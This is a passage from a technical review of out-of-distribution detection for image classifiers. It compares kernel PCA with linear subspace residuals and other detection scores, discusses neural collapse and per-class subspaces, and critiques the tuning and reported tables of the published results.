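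Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank the scores within each test and then average the ranks. They put scores in the same top group if pairwise tests at the 5% level can't separate them from the best score or from one another. The main members of these groups are:

| Novel inputs | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, highest output | linear PCA, ViM, NNGuide, Mahalanobis++ and others |
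| Mid | energy, cosine with class weights, distance to class boundaries | kernel PCA, for three of four familiar data sets |
| Far | cosine with class weights, distance to class boundaries, NNGuide | ViM, ViM's linear residual, pNML |

(pNML measures how much the prediction would change if the last layer could adapt to each possible label.)

On VGG-13, kernel PCA is not among the most frequent members of the top groups under any of the three training methods. NeCo, which is one of the frequent members, is close to a linear residual. Its basic form divides the length of a feature vector's projection onto the principal subspace by the length of the whole vector. By the Pythagorean theorem, this ranks inputs exactly as the cosine-normalized residual does if both methods use the same subspace and neither subtracts the mean. A linear method that corrects for vector length was therefore more competitive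 than kernel PCA on these networks.

On the transformer, kernel PCA leads on mid inputs, and linear residuals are more competitive on near and far ones. For CIFAR-100, kernel PCA is the only member of the top group for mid inputs, so the tests separated it from linear PCA and every other score. However, the tests do not correct for the number of pairs compared, which weakens this evidence. With a correction, kernel PCA stays in the top group for the same three familiar data sets, but the transformer's groups grow from an average of 2.5 members to 4.3. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that kernel PCA is among the best scores for mid inputs, but not that it beats linear PCA there. The rankings also pool two closely related measures of the same networks, which probably makes the p-values too small.

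The result also depends on how the novel sets are grouped. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used an existing two-group scheme, which omits the three small-image scene sets and puts SVHN with Places365 and Textures. Under this scheme, linear PCA and pNML were the leading methods on the far sets for CIFAR-10, and kernel PCA was no longer among them. For CIFAR-100, eight methods led on the far sets, including kernel PCA, ViM and ViM's linear residual. Kernel PCA's lead on mid inputs may therefore come largely from the small-image scene sets.

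### Neural collapse

The benchmark links these rankings to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier's features to contract towards the mean of their class. In full collapse, the class means are also equally spaced and line up with the classifier's weight vectors. One of the benchmark's eight collapse measures equals 2 − 2a, where a is the overall cosine similarity between the centred class means and the weights. Its values imply that a is between 0.94 and 0.98 for VGG-13, but only between 0.37 and 0.57 for the fine-tuned transformer.

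This could explain why the residuals matter more on the transformer. If all familiar inputs of a class have nearly the same feature vector, the familiar region is a set of tight clusters with no extended shape for a subspace to describe, and comparing a new vector with the class weights captures most of the relevant information. When the clusters are loose and not aligned with the weights, the shape of the region contains more information that a residual can use.

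Networks with similar collapse measurements have similar rankings of scores. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity is 0.70 for the transformers and between 0.37 and 0.63 for the three kinds of VGG-13. The correlation weakens but remains significant after controlling for accuracy on familiar data.

However, VGG-13 and the transformer differ in architecture and pre-training as well as in collapse, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference favours the residuals. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also trained a model to predict the best scores from the collapse measurements alone. It worked well when they moved from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, another convolutional network, but on fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet models it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size. Measuring collapse is therefore not yet a reliable way to decide whether a transformer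 needs a curved subspace.

### One flat subspace per class

The benchmark also tests a detector that fits a separate flat subspace to each class, a compromise between a single flat subspace and a curved one. For each input, the detector measures the residual from the subspace of the class the network predicts.

Suppose class A contains (−3,0) and (3,0), and class B contains (0,−3) and (0,3). A single PCA fitted to all four vectors finds two equal eigenvalues. Keeping only the horizontal direction gives the class B vectors residuals of 3, while the novel vector (2,2) has a residual of 2. Keeping both directions gives every vector a residual of 0. If each class instead has its own PCA with one direction, all four familiar vectors have a residual of 0, and (2,2) has a residual of 2 whichever class the network predicts.

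On VGG-13, fitting a separate subspace for each class improved the linear residual in all 32 comparisons, by an average of 38.6 points on the benchmark's AUGRC scale. On the transformer, it improved the residual in 26 of 32, by an average of 11.6 points. Kernel PCA on VGG-13 gained almost nothing from the same change, improving in 38 of 72 comparisons (p = 0.30). A Gaussian kernel can already follow several separate clusters, which a single flat subspace cannot do, so dividing the data by class helps kernel PCA little.

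Several flat subspaces may therefore provide some of the benefit of a curved one. This would be practical on ImageNet, because storing 50 directions for each of 1,000 classes takes about 410 megabytes at four bytes per number, and scoring an image uses only one class's directions. Fang and colleagues compare kernel PCA with a single flat subspace, so their ImageNet results don't show whether kernel PCA would beat this stronger linear method.

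Other recent linear methods also differ in how they obtain the subspace. Wang and colleagues take it from the classifier's weights, while *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* learns it using example outliers. These outliers give a detector information that kernel PCA lacks, so a fair test of whether nonlinearity helps would use the same outliers to learn both a linear and a nonlinear subspace.

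Mahalanobis++ is another strong alternative that needs no kernel, but its ranking varies with the network. It was the best score for 34% of the 47 ImageNet models in the benchmark, more than any other score. On the contrastive ResNet-50, however, its FPR95 is 45.02%, almost 10 points worse than cosine PCA.

### Tuning and reproducibility

Kernel PCA has more settings than linear PCA, and its results are sensitive to them, especially with landmarks. The 2024 paper lists manual kernel selection and careful tuning as a limitation. In their 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues describe no validation set for choosing γ or q, and their sensitivity plots show averages over the same four novel sets that they use for the final results. If they picked the settings that performed best on those sets, the published figures overstate the detectors' performance. The landmark detector, which has the best published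 results, would benefit most from this, and cosine PCA would benefit less because it has only q to tune.

The independent benchmark avoids this problem by tuning every score on familiar validation data. But it tunes them to separate correct from incorrect classifications, which is a different task from detecting novel inputs, so the chosen kernel width may not suit novelty detection. The benchmark also limits kernel PCA's explained variance ratio to between 85% and 99%, just below the range that Fang and colleagues recommend for landmarks. These choices may partly explain kernel PCA's weak results on VGG-13. A better procedure would tune γ and q on one novel set and test on the others, rotating through all four.

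The 2025 paper also gives one figure for each detector, with no spread over repeated draws of the random frequencies. The choice of test images adds a standard error of only about 0.2 points to a four-set average, so it can't explain a 10-point difference. The effects of redrawing the frequencies and retraining the network are unknown. The 1.0-point lead of random features over the linear residual with ReAct is too small to rely on until those effects are measured.

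Errors in the published tables are another reason to be careful with small differences. One baseline, a gradient method combined with ReAct, has an FPR95 of 0.00% and an AUROC of 100% on Places, although more than half of the images there show an object from an ImageNet class. Its FPR95 on SUN is 45.34%. Another baseline, LINe, does much better on Places than on iNaturalist, the reverse of the usual order, which suggests that someone swapped the columns. Both rows are for competing methods, so the errors affect the ranking but not the kernel PCA figures. Fang and colleagues have released their code, so others can check the tables and repeat the experiments with several random draws.

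All of these experiments use image classifiers. Even among these networks, the kernel's advantage varies from 1 to 10 points, depending on feature lengths, training method and possibly neural collapse. Language model activations could differ in all of these respects, so the image results give little basis for predicting whether a curved subspace would help with them.
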